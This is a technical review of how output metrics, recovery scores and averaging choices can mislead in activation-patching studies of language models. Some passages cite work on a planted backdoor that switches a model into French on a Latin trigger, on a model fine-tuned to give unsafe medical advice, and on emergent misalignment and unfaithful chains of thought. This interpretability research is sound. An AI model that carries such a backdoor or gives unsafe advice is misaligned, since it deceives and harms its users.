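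The margin gave the correct result in this control, but the control shows how a margin could rise for the wrong reason. Both logits fell by several nats, and the sign of the change in margin depended on which fell further. Wang also points out that another item usually has a different right answer. The substituted activation may therefore fail because it represents the wrong word, or because it lacks the link between the word and its new meaning. Using an activation from an item with the same right answer would separate these explanations.

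### A margin that moves while the answer stays the same

A patch can change the margin a lot without changing the model's answer. This happens when the foil or some third token still scores highest.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, while studying how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the largest of several numbers. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the maximum of 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt asks for the maximum of 12 and 61. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run makes the model answer 12, rather than 99 as one might expect. The model seems to find the position of the largest number and then read off the number there, and the patch transfers the position.

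A margin between 99 and 61 could have missed this effect. Hindupur and colleagues instead used the margin between the first-digit logits of 12 and 61, the two numbers in the corrupted prompt. They applied the usual recovery formula to this margin and called the result position recovery. They also measured interchange accuracy, the proportion of patched runs in which the first digit of 12 had the highest logit in the vocabulary.

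With two numbers, patching one residual-stream plane, which encodes both numbers, often changed the answer. Interchange accuracy was 81% when the first number differed between the prompts and 94.8% when the second did. With three numbers, interchange accuracy was near zero when the first or second number differed, so Hindupur and colleagues relied on position recovery. They state that in these cases position recovery measures how far the margin moves, not whether the answer changes. The model also appears to run two computations in parallel with three numbers, so patching one may leave the other to determine the output.

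The three-number result is therefore evidence that the patched directions influence the choice, but not that they determine it. The score also gives only an approximate size for that influence, because 12 isn't a possible answer to the clean prompt. Its margin on that prompt can be negative, and a patch with the full effect may not score 1.

Counting changed answers can also mislead if only the first token is checked. When Hindupur and colleagues copied the whole layer-13 state at the second number, the first digit was as intended in 98% of cases, but the whole number was as intended in only 11.5%. In one example, the clean numbers were 71 and 89, and the corrupted ones were 71 and 52. The patched model answered 59, combining the first digit of 52 with the last digit of 89. A margin between first digits can't distinguish 59 from the correct answer, 52.

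The gap can be wider when the model writes whole sentences. A forum post describes an exploratory experiment that added a direction to a model's internal states at layer 15. The direction was the average difference between the internal states of this model and those of a copy fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. On multiple-choice medical questions, the logit of the safe option minus that of the unsafe one fell from +25.1 to −0.2. A random direction of the same size left it at +19.9. By this measure, the added direction almost completely removed the model's preference for safe advice.

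The author also had the model write answers to 15 questions, and another language model graded them without knowing which condition each came from.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical-advice direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Nine of the 15 answers were still safe, and only one more was unsafe than with the random direction. With so few questions and a single random seed, the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be chance. The two tests also measure different things, since choosing between written options isn't the same as composing advice. A margin of −0.2 is practically a tie, so it shows that the model no longer favoured the safe option, but not that it favoured the unsafe one. At higher strengths the random direction also made the margin collapse, as we'd expect if general damage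 flattens the logits.

In a second test, the author copied the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one. The margin on unrelated science questions rose by 4.3 logits, while accuracy on them stayed at 100%. Margins also ranked some remedies in the wrong order. An instruction to be safe gave a higher medical margin (+12.7) than three examples of safe answers (+11.7), but it produced only 10 safe answers out of 36, compared with 23 for the examples.

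A partial change in the margin is still informative. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer the margin to accuracy when patching single components, because several components often contribute to the same decision. A component that consistently removes half of the margin may never change the answer alone, but three such components together would. It is a mistake, however, to say that one such component changed the model's answer. Reporting the proportion of changed answers and reading some of the generated text help prevent this mistake.

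### Patches chosen for their effect

So far the researcher has picked a site and measured what happened. It is also possible to search for the patch with the largest effect. *Subspace patching* copies only part of an activation, often its component along a single direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, patching from activation $\mathbf{a}$ into activation $\mathbf{b}$ gives

$$\mathbf{b}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

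Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which patching pushes the output as far as possible towards the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that this direction may be unrelated to how the model normally gets its answer.

Their toy example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output $2h_2 + h_3$. The output always equals the input, and it depends on the input only through $h_3$. The first hidden value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero.

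Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the run with input 5, even though the patch leaves the third value, which carries the signal, unchanged. The difference in the first value between the two runs moves the second value away from zero, which never happens in an ordinary run. Patching either of the first two values alone doesn't change the output.

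Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. They patched only at the last token, between sentences that had the same names in the opposite order, to try to make the model predict the repeated name. They measured success by the percentage fall in the right name's margin over the repeated one, where 100% means a tie on average. They also measured interchange accuracy, here the proportion of patches after which the model predicted the repeated name.

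| Patch | Fall in margin | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching a single learned direction within it removed almost half of the margin. Earlier work on this task had found no significant role for the layer. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. The learned direction depends heavily on those dimensions. Removing its component in them cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, which shouldn't happen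 if the direction really carries information.

Testing on new prompts doesn't expose the problem, since Makelov and colleagues had already tested with different names and sentence templates. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The residual stream direction held up much better, keeping most of its effect when they removed the part that the three name mover heads don't read.

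Interchange accuracy would have been less misleading here, because 4.2% looks like a failed patch, but it doesn't always prevent this mistake. In GPT-2 XL, learned directions of the same kind did change the model's answers to factual prompts, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". This effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the margin.

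### A disputed illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch activates a normally dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation.

The toy network shows why the matter is hard to settle. If its hidden layer is described with a different set of axes, the "illusory" direction can become the one that carries the signal, while the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair. The network still computes the same function. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in their real examples, a similar change of axes would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

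Their result can be described equivalently by saying that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry information about the order of the names, but whose effects normally cancel. When one of them is patched, their effects no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues expect to find illusory directions in every MLP between two components that communicate, and they find it implausible that such pairs would be a real part of the computation in all of these MLPs. Both descriptions predict the same change in the margin, so a better output metric wouldn't help to choose between them.

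### When part of a state does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz ask a narrower question that doesn't require agreement on what counts as dormant: why can part of an activation have a larger effect than all of it? Suppose the change is small enough to treat the margin as a linear function of the activation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which shows how sensitive the margin is to each direction. Then

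$$\text{effect of the whole} = w\cdot\Delta, \qquad \text{effect along } d = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

If we split the activation into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. If $w = (0, 1)$ instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, because the input changes nothing that the output depends on. Patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This second case is the simplest form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues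 describe.

Training for a large effect favours these in-between directions. When all the prompt pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between that gradient and the average change in the activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the final residual vector, on tasks that contrast the same two answers throughout. At that angle, one direction could have about 3.3 times the effect of the entire vector.

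They tested DAS on this vector in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole vector reproduces the other run's output exactly, so the correct effect size is known. When they trained the direction with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the desired answer, its effect exceeded that of the whole vector in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect for each model ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole vector.

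They then changed only the training objective, so that it penalised any departure, in either direction, from the effect of switching the entire input. From the same starting points, the median distance from that effect was now 3.0%. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective, not from a cleaner representation of the concept.

Inside the network, in the six smallest models, copying the direction trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change of input reached. In one example, the input to Qwen2.5-0.5B was a film review whose wording changed from positive to negative. At the review's verb in layer 10, copying the whole state produced 9% of the effect of switching the input, and copying the learned direction produced 86%. Much of the direction's excess effect came from changes in attention, since 58% of the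 total excess across the six models disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed.

The practical remedy is to patch the whole state at the same site and report its effect next to the learned direction's. Interchange accuracy can't replace this comparison, because once the whole-state patch changes the answer, a direction with three times its effect on the margin gets the same score.

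The whole state isn't always a reliable reference either. In the number-comparison task, copying the full layer-13 state at the first number gave the intended first digit in 7.2% of cases, while copying a single direction found by DAS gave it in 94%. Training may have inflated the second figure, but the full state also carries other information about the clean number, such as its digits, which may interfere with the result. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can find shortcuts, and they support their account by identifying an attention head that copies the first number's information to the second number's position and 12 neurons that help with the comparison. Freezing those neurons greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane that encodes both numbers.

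## When does the recovery formula itself distort the result?

A recovery score divides the change a patch makes in the metric by the metric's gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This puts prompts with different gaps on a common scale, but it also magnifies small changes when the gap is small. A patch that changes the metric by 0.1 recovers 2.5% of a gap of 4, but 100% of a gap of 0.1.

### Gaps that are tiny or have the wrong sign

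The contrastive margin usually has a large gap when the corrupted prompt has an answer of its own. Hindupur and colleagues report average gaps of 10 to 13 logits in their number-comparison task. Researchers can also ensure a positive gap by keeping only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, because the clean margin is then above zero and the corrupted margin is below zero.

This filter doesn't help with a confidence scalar, because a model that answers both prompts correctly may be equally sure of both. Suppose entropy is 0.50 in the clean run and 0.52 in the corrupted run, and a patch makes the model more confident, lowering entropy by 0.10. Recovery is −0.10 / −0.02, or 500%. In another prompt pair, the clean value is 0.52 and the corrupted value is 0.50, so the same drop in entropy gives a recovery of −500%.

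Now suppose a researcher uses every pair in both directions, so that each prompt is clean once and corrupted once. Reversing a pair also exchanges the right answer and the foil, and these two exchanges cancel in the margin:

$$(z_f - z_r)_{\text{corrupted}} - (z_f - z_r)_{\text{clean}} = (z_r - z_f)_{\text{clean}} - (z_r - z_f)_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

The margin's gap therefore stays the same. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so its gap changes sign, and the entropy gaps across the whole dataset add up to exactly zero.

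A margin can have a tiny gap too, especially in a control experiment where the researcher expects nothing to happen. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model with a planted backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when it sees a nine-token Latin phrase. They measured the mean logit of a set of French tokens minus the mean logit of a set of English tokens. The median was about 5.5 with the phrase in place and −0.9 after they replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise, a gap of about 6.4.

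For the control, Kulumba and colleagues put the nine tokens in random order, which usually doesn't trigger the switch. The clean and corrupted values differed by only about 0.25, so an incidental change of 0.1 would be 40% of the control's gap but less than 2% of the gap in the main experiment. They therefore plotted the control in logits instead of percentages. The patched values stayed flat across all layers, while those in the main experiment rose from about −1.0 to 5.5.

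### Two ways to average

Most studies report an average over many prompts, and there are two ways to compute it. In this example, the gain is the patched value minus the corrupted value.

| Prompt | Gap | Gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 300% |
| Both, added together | 4.1 | 2.3 | 56% |

The mean of the two recovery scores is 175%, but the total gain divided by the total gap is 56%. Writing $G_i$ for the gap on prompt $i$ and $R_i$ for its recovery, the second figure is

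$$\frac{\sum_i G_i R_i}{\sum_i G_i},$$

which is an average of the same scores weighted by the gaps. The second prompt has half the weight in the mean of ratios and about 2% in the ratio of sums. The two averages agree if recovery is the same on every prompt, and more generally if it is uncorrelated with the size of the gap.

The mean of ratios describes the average prompt, and the ratio of sums describes how much of the total gap the patch restored. Neither is the single correct measure, but a few prompts with tiny gaps can dominate the mean of ratios.

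The ratio of sums can also be misleading when gaps have different signs. If two prompts have gaps of 1 and −0.9 and gains of 0.5 and 0.3, their recoveries are 50% and −33%. The gaps add up to only 0.1, so the ratio of sums is 800%. Changing the averaging method therefore doesn't make recovery scores reliable for entropy, whose gaps can easily be positive or negative.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the choice of average matters for a well-known result. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for the John and Mary task accounts for 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, which they calculated by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. This score doesn't subtract a corrupted value, but it has the same problem with division, because the full model's logit difference can be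 close to zero or negative on some prompts.

When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt separately, some scores were above 10,000%, and few were close to 100%. They consider the mean of these ratios the more natural measure, and it differed substantially from the ratio of means. An overall figure of 87% doesn't show how much the circuit's performance varies between prompts, but a few extreme scores can make the mean of ratios almost meaningless. If 99 prompts score 87% and one scores 10,000%, the mean is 186%.

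The score also depends heavily on how the researcher isolates the circuit, even after a careful choice between the two averages. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention heads outside the circuit with averages over other prompts. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the individual connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between the averages, but the figures in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) allow a rough check. Liu gave Pythia-1B eight labelled examples followed by a description of a dog. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the model answered "cat". Liu then patched in the attention outputs of three layers, taken at the last token of a prompt with balanced labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 on the balanced prompt. Recovery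 calculated from these averages is 97.0%, close to the 98.4% that Liu reports from item-by-item patching.

The reported figure is presumably a mean of ratios, since Liu excluded individual observations with a gap below 0.01, only three out of 400. The average gap was 0.39, and 90% of gaps were above about 0.20, which means few ratios had a small denominator. We'd expect the close agreement with such data, and it is weak evidence about tasks with smaller gaps. Liu helpfully published the size of the gaps, so readers can judge this for themselves.

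The mean of ratios is still in use. Hindupur and colleagues compute recovery for each example and then average. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), which asks models whether they have become safer or riskier, does the same. Its metric is the log-probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier", and it averages recovery over 500 combinations of templates and pairs, patching each in both directions. Reversing the direction changes the sign of the gap but not its size, so a combination with a tiny gap contributes two unstable scores.

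One precaution is to check the denominator before dividing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero. The paper computes this interval by repeatedly resampling the data, drawing the numerator and denominator together to preserve their correlation. A researcher could apply the same rule to the average gap in a patching experiment.

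Passing this test doesn't make the ratio precise. In the study's example, the interval for one denominator ran from 0.0155 to 0.0376, so the largest plausible value was 2.4 times the smallest. The test also doesn't require the denominator to be positive. Four of the five candidate denominators for that ratio were reliably negative, and a negative denominator reverses the meaning of a recovery score.

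### Replacing percentages with ranks

Another solution is to avoid division. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* examines models that score how likely two passages are to have the same authors. The clean run processes a passage by the same authors as a reference text, and the corrupted run processes a passage by different authors. One type of model gives scores in a narrow range, so the gap between the two runs' scores can be very small.

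The study's main measure is therefore rank recovery, the proportion of cases in which the patched model still ranks the same-author passage above the other. It includes only cases the unpatched model ranks correctly, and chance level is 0.5. Each case counts as 0 or 1, however small its gap. By this measure, models that average all their token vectors before comparing passages pass 0.75 at layer 10. Two other types, which compare tokens or pairs of tokens directly, pass 0.75 at layers 15 and 16.

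Rank recovery discards the size of the effect. A patch that leaves the right passage ahead by 0.001 counts as much as one that leaves it ahead by 0.3, so near-ties can still add noise. Rank recovery was also too coarse to show how the effect develops early in training, so the study went back to percentages for that analysis, despite their instability.

### What a score above 100% means

Even with a large, positive gap, whether a score can exceed 100%, and by how much, depends on the scalar. If $M_{\max}$ is the largest value the scalar can take, the highest possible recovery is

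$$R_{\max} = \frac{M_{\max} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The highest possible recovery is 100% only when the clean run has the metric's maximum value. A probability can't exceed 1, but in Liu's experiment the average probability of "dog" on the balanced prompt was 0.443. The highest possible recovery for those averages is therefore 0.952/0.395, or 241%. Logits and margins have no fixed maximum, so recovery measured with them has no upper limit.

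Liu found several scores above 100%. Patching the most effective attention head recovered 16.7% of the gap, the top two 39.1%, the top four 87.6%, and the top eight 129.8%. Liu attributes the last score to the eight heads jointly overshooting the balanced prompt. If the average gap was the same as in the main experiment, the probability of "dog" reached about 0.56, which is an ordinary value for a probability.

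An overshoot does matter when researchers rank patches by recovery. Liu tried all 560 sets of three layers and ranked the set from the main experiment second, at 113.5%, behind another at 125.4%. If the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour on the balanced prompt, the second-ranked set did better because its score is closer to 100%. By the same standard, patching four heads, at 87.6%, came closer than patching eight, at 129.8%.

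The source of the patched activations can also raise a score above 100%. When Liu patched in activations averaged over balanced prompts instead of those from the matching prompt, recovery rose from 98.4% to 108.1%. Liu treats the difference as a small upward bias.

Kulumba and colleagues found a similar effect in the opposite direction. They copied corrupted activations at the last token into the clean run and measured how much of the preference for French disappeared. With noise as the corruption, the loss exceeded 100% at every layer, so the patched run favoured French even less than the fully corrupted run did. With common English words instead of noise, the loss was about 95%. They conclude that the noisy activations push the output away from French, so the excess comes from the choice of corruption and doesn't show that the site is especially important.

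Noise made the gap narrower than English words did, although Kulumba and colleagues had also worried that it would widen the gap artificially, because it sometimes caused the model to write fragments of code or repeated characters. The median corrupted value was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with English words, which gives gaps of about 6.4 and 7.9. For the same gain, recovery would therefore be nearly a quarter higher with noise. The two methods still agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. The different denominators can't explain this, because they would make the score with noise higher. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that noise had ruined the other tokens of the Latin phrase, which later attention heads still needed to read.

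### Does a score above 1 prove that a patch is broken?

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, is stricter about high scores. The experiments add a right or wrong answer to a question, such as 911 or 999 for the US emergency number. Marín copied the residual stream at one layer from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, and measured recovery using the right answer's logit.

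Average recovery was about zero in the middle and late layers of LLaMA-2 13B, and about 0.2 in those of Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was 1.13 in the middle layers and 1.01 in the late layers, and it reached 1.38 on one category of questions. Marín excluded StableLM, concluding that its patch was invalid because recovery "cannot legitimately exceed 1" and because a patch at the first layer can't supply the later computation that produces the answer.

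The claim about exceeding 1 is wrong as a general rule. Liu's eight heads are a counterexample, and Hindupur and colleagues state that their recovery score need not lie between 0 and 1. Marín's own scalar is a logit, which has no maximum, so the formula allows a valid patch to score 1.38.

The argument about the first layer doesn't hold either. A patch doesn't have to supply the later computation, because the model carries it out after the patch. Kulumba and colleagues showed this by restoring the clean activations at every token of the Latin phrase. Recovery was about 100% from layer 0 onwards, as it should be, because they had corrupted only those tokens.

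This reasoning raises a question about Marín's other two models. The main description of the method says that the two runs contain the same question and differ only in a final one-token answer. In these models, the computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so everything before the answer is identical in both runs. Copying the residual stream at the answer token should then reproduce the clean output exactly, whichever layer is patched. Recovery should be 1 at every layer, and the values near zero in LLaMA-2 would be the suspicious ones. However, some of Marín's example answers are whole sentences. With those, the runs differ at several tokens, and patching one of them could have almost any effect.

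The StableLM patch was probably still faulty. Marín traced the problem to code that copied activations from the wrong layer, so every patch carried information from near the end of the model. The spread of the scores also suggests a fault. If the runs differed only in the last token, a correct patch would score 1 on every question and the standard deviation would be 0, but it was 0.80 in the middle layers and 0.89 in the late ones.

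The authorship study's result is also puzzling, because it found high recovery only from the middle layers onwards. If a patch replaced the internal states for an entire passage, the later layers would repeat the clean run, and recovery would be complete whichever layer was patched. The study's patches presumably replaced less than the whole passage.

A more reliable way to find a broken patch is to run one whose correct result is already known. An identity patch writes a run's own activation back into that run, so it should leave the output unchanged. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) includes this check, and two of its five models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed it. The paper therefore attributes their weak and unstable results to a corrupted patching signal and doesn't treat them as evidence against its findings in the other models. An identity patch would probably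 have exposed Marín's coding error too, since writing a nearly final activation into an early layer should change the output even when the activation comes from the same run.

Restoring every position where the two runs differ tests the other end of the scale, because recovery must then be 1, apart from rounding. Both tests work with any scalar metric that differs between the two runs, and they can catch a faulty patch even when its scores all fall between 0 and 1.

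## Which scalar fits which claim?

A confidence scalar is poor evidence that a patch has restored the model's ability to do a task, but it suits a claim about confidence itself. A claim that the patched model behaves just like the original needs a scalar that covers the whole output distribution, and a claim that it solves the problem needs one that scores the answers it writes.

### Where a model holds its stated confidence

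*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* investigates where a model forms the confidence it reports in words. The prompt gave Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, a trivia question and the short answer the model had given earlier. It then listed ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which the model named a class. The researchers corrupted the prompt by replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages over 100 other prompts. They then restored the clean residual stream at one token and one layer at a time, using 200 questions on which the model had reported high confidence.

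The corruption pushed reported confidence down to the lowest class. Restoring the newline right after the answer recovered part of it, peaking at 24.3% at layer 25. Restoring the next token, as a control, gave −1.4%, although the corruption had changed the activations at both tokens by similar amounts. Restoring the final colon gave nearly full recovery, but only in late layers, as expected, since the model computes its output from that token.

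The newline result is more informative because at the newline the model has read the question and the answer but not the request for a confidence rating. It therefore seems to evaluate the answer before reading the request, and to use that evaluation later.

The researchers scored these patches in three ways:

- The stated confidence, taken as the midpoint of the named class's range.
- The logit of the class named in the clean run, minus the mean logit of the other nine classes.
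- The share of runs in which the top class differs from the clean run's.

Recovery measures can disagree. Suppose the model outputs "Almost certain" (0.95) in the clean run, "No chance" (0.05) in the corrupted run and "Highly likely" (0.85) in the patched run. Stated confidence has recovered by 0.80/0.90, or 89%. But if the measure counts only an exact match with the clean run's confidence class, recovery is zero.

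Using only high-confidence questions also keeps the sign of the recovery score's denominator the same across the dataset. The denominator is the gap in stated confidence between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the corruption lowers confidence on these questions, whereas the entropy gap between two ordinary prompts can be positive or negative.

### Stated confidence is not entropy

At the final colon, the model assigns probabilities to the names of confidence classes. Low entropy there means that most of the probability is on one name. If "No chance" has a probability of 0.95, that is the largest probability, but the stated confidence is 0.05. A patch could therefore return entropy to its clean value while changing the report from "Almost certain" to "No chance".

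The model's certainty while it writes the answer is closer in meaning to stated confidence, but the two are only weakly related. In Gemma 3 27B, the average log-probability of the answer tokens explained 8.4% of the variance in stated confidence, a correlation of 0.29. Six summaries of those log-probabilities together explained 10%, and the activation at the newline explained a further 38% at the best layer. For comparison, the model's ratings of the same questions under two different prompts had a correlation of 0.63.

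Patching results support the same conclusion. The model computes the logits for the first answer token from the activation at the last token before the answer. Restoring that activation did not restore stated confidence, so stated confidence isn't simply a readout of the signal that produced the answer.

Researchers who claim that a patch restores confidence should therefore specify which kind of confidence they mean. Entropy and the largest probability measure how concentrated the next-token prediction is, while the class midpoint measures the confidence stated in the model's output. The largest logit is a poor measure of either, as Patch C in the three-token example illustrates.

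### Confidence and error detection

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, used the same corruption in a different test. They showed Gemma 3 27B a question with its own earlier answer and asked whether the answer was correct, to which the model replied "Y" or "N". Their main measure was the sensitivity index from signal detection theory,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

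where $H$ is the share of correct answers that the model approves, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it approves, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that approves correct and wrong answers equally often has a $d'$ of 0. In the study's full set of questions, Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, and its $d'$ was 1.67.

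On the 1,000 questions used for patching, $d'$ was 1.17 in the clean run and 0.09 in the corrupted run. Recovery is calculated from these two values, and the table shows the best result at each token where patching helped.

| Restored token | Layer | $d'$ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | 106% |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | 107% |

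Patching two other tokens after the newline had no effect at any layer, although a linear probe could predict the model's verdict from their activations.

The newline matters for both stated confidence and error detection, but the 24% and 74% figures come from different prompts and different scalars, so they don't estimate the same quantity. In the reverse test, replacing the newline's activation with an average partly disrupted stated confidence but left $d'$ almost unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues found that the last answer token carries much of the same information, so the model could still detect errors without the newline. Neither experiment alone is enough to conclude that the newline holds the model's confidence.

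They also used a graded measure, $\log P(\text{Y}) - \log P(\text{N})$, which averaged 14.20 in the clean run and −4.15 in the corrupted run. It tracks how strongly the model favors "Y", which is the right verdict only when the answer is correct, so it is not a contrastive margin between right and wrong verdicts. If a patch added 18.35 to the measure on every question, the average would return to its clean value, a recovery of 100%. But the model would approve almost every answer, including its mistakes, and its $d'$ would stay near zero.

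A researcher can turn the graded measure into a test of error detection by averaging it separately over correct and wrong answers and subtracting the second average from the first. This cancels any shift that affects all questions equally. In this experiment, the raw average and $d'$ identified the same three tokens, so the problem doesn't seem to have affected the conclusions.

### Restoring the whole distribution

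Some claims are about the model's whole next-token distribution. For example, a researcher who says that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour usually means that it reproduces the model's mistakes and uncertainty too. KL divergence from the clean run fits this claim because it is zero only when every token has the same probability in both runs. If the clean run gives a wrong answer, full recovery means restoring that wrong answer.

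KL divergence becomes hard to interpret when the clean run is nearly certain of one token. The table shows why, for a model that chooses between two tokens. It gives the odds of the clean run's preferred token against the other.

| Odds in the clean run | Odds in the other run | Fall in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2.3 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 2.3 | 0.0007 |
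| 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 9.2 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 18.4 | 9.2 |

The first two rows have the same fall in logit difference, but the divergence is almost 600 times as large in the first. When the model is nearly certain, the divergence barely changes until the preferred token's lead is almost gone, then grows by roughly one nat for each further nat that the logit difference falls. If the corruption doesn't reduce the lead that far, the denominator of the recovery score is tiny. For example, if the corrupted run's divergence is 0.0007, a patch that raises it to 0.0014 has a recovery of −100%, although neither run is likely to output a different token.

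Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ran into a problem of this kind while studying chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. They wanted to know whether an answer depends on the prompt in ways that the written reasoning doesn't convey. To measure this, they blocked the answer tokens from attending directly to the prompt and computed the KL divergence between the normal and blocked answer distributions.

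In a model trained to repair faulty code, whose answers had become nearly deterministic, this KL divergence depended strongly but not monotonically on the entropy of the model's normal output distribution. A gradient-based measure, the share of the answer's sensitivity that comes from prompt tokens, changed much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues suggest that large divergences can arise partly because comparing two sharply peaked distributions is unstable. They therefore used the gradient measure as their main metric and KL divergence as a secondary check.

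They blocked attention rather than patching activations, so their result doesn't show how often KL recovery fails in a patching sweep. But a KL recovery score makes the same comparison between peaked distributions. Reporting the clean run's entropy and the unnormalised divergences would let readers see when this is likely to affect the score.

### Comparing logits instead of probabilities

Another way to judge the whole output is to compare the patch's effect on all the logits with the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Let $\tilde z$ be the vector of logits after subtracting their mean, and let $\Delta = \tilde z_{\text{clean}} - \tilde z_{\text{corrupted}}$. Projecting the patch's effect onto $\Delta$ gives

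$$R_{\text{proj}} = \frac{(\tilde z_{\text{patched}} - \tilde z_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\Delta}{\Delta\cdot\Delta}.$$

This is the usual recovery formula with $M = \Delta\cdot\tilde z$, a sum of the logits weighted by how much the corruption changed each one. When only two logits differ between the runs, by equal and opposite amounts, the formula gives the same recovery as the margin between those two tokens.

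The projection uses logits rather than probabilities, so it doesn't flatten out when the model is nearly certain. But it also includes tokens the model would never output. Suppose the corruption changes the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 3 in opposite directions, and changes 50,000 other logits by 0.1 each. The two names contribute 18 to $\Delta\cdot\Delta$, and the other tokens contribute 500. A patch could then get a high score without restoring the logits of either name.

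The projection also ignores any change at right angles to $\Delta$. A patch can therefore have a recovery of 100% and still alter the output in ways that the clean run doesn't. These extra changes can be detected with the cosine similarity between the patch's effect and $\Delta$, because they lower it below 1.

Sometimes a claim concerns several particular outputs and not the entire vocabulary. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 tiny models on groups of three tokens, in which one token stood for a cause and the other two for its effects. The tokens came in random order, so after seeing one effect, a model had to be ready to predict either the cause or the other effect. Bayes's rule links these two predictions. If each effect matches the cause 90% of the time, and the model gives one value of the cause a probability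 of 0.9, then the matching value of the other effect should have a probability of

$$0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82.$$

Mohammadpour and Franke identified a direction in the residual stream that seemed to encode the model's belief about the cause. They moved the activation along this direction by different amounts and measured both predictions. The predictions changed together approximately as Bayes's rule requires, with the smallest error where the effects depended most strongly on the cause.

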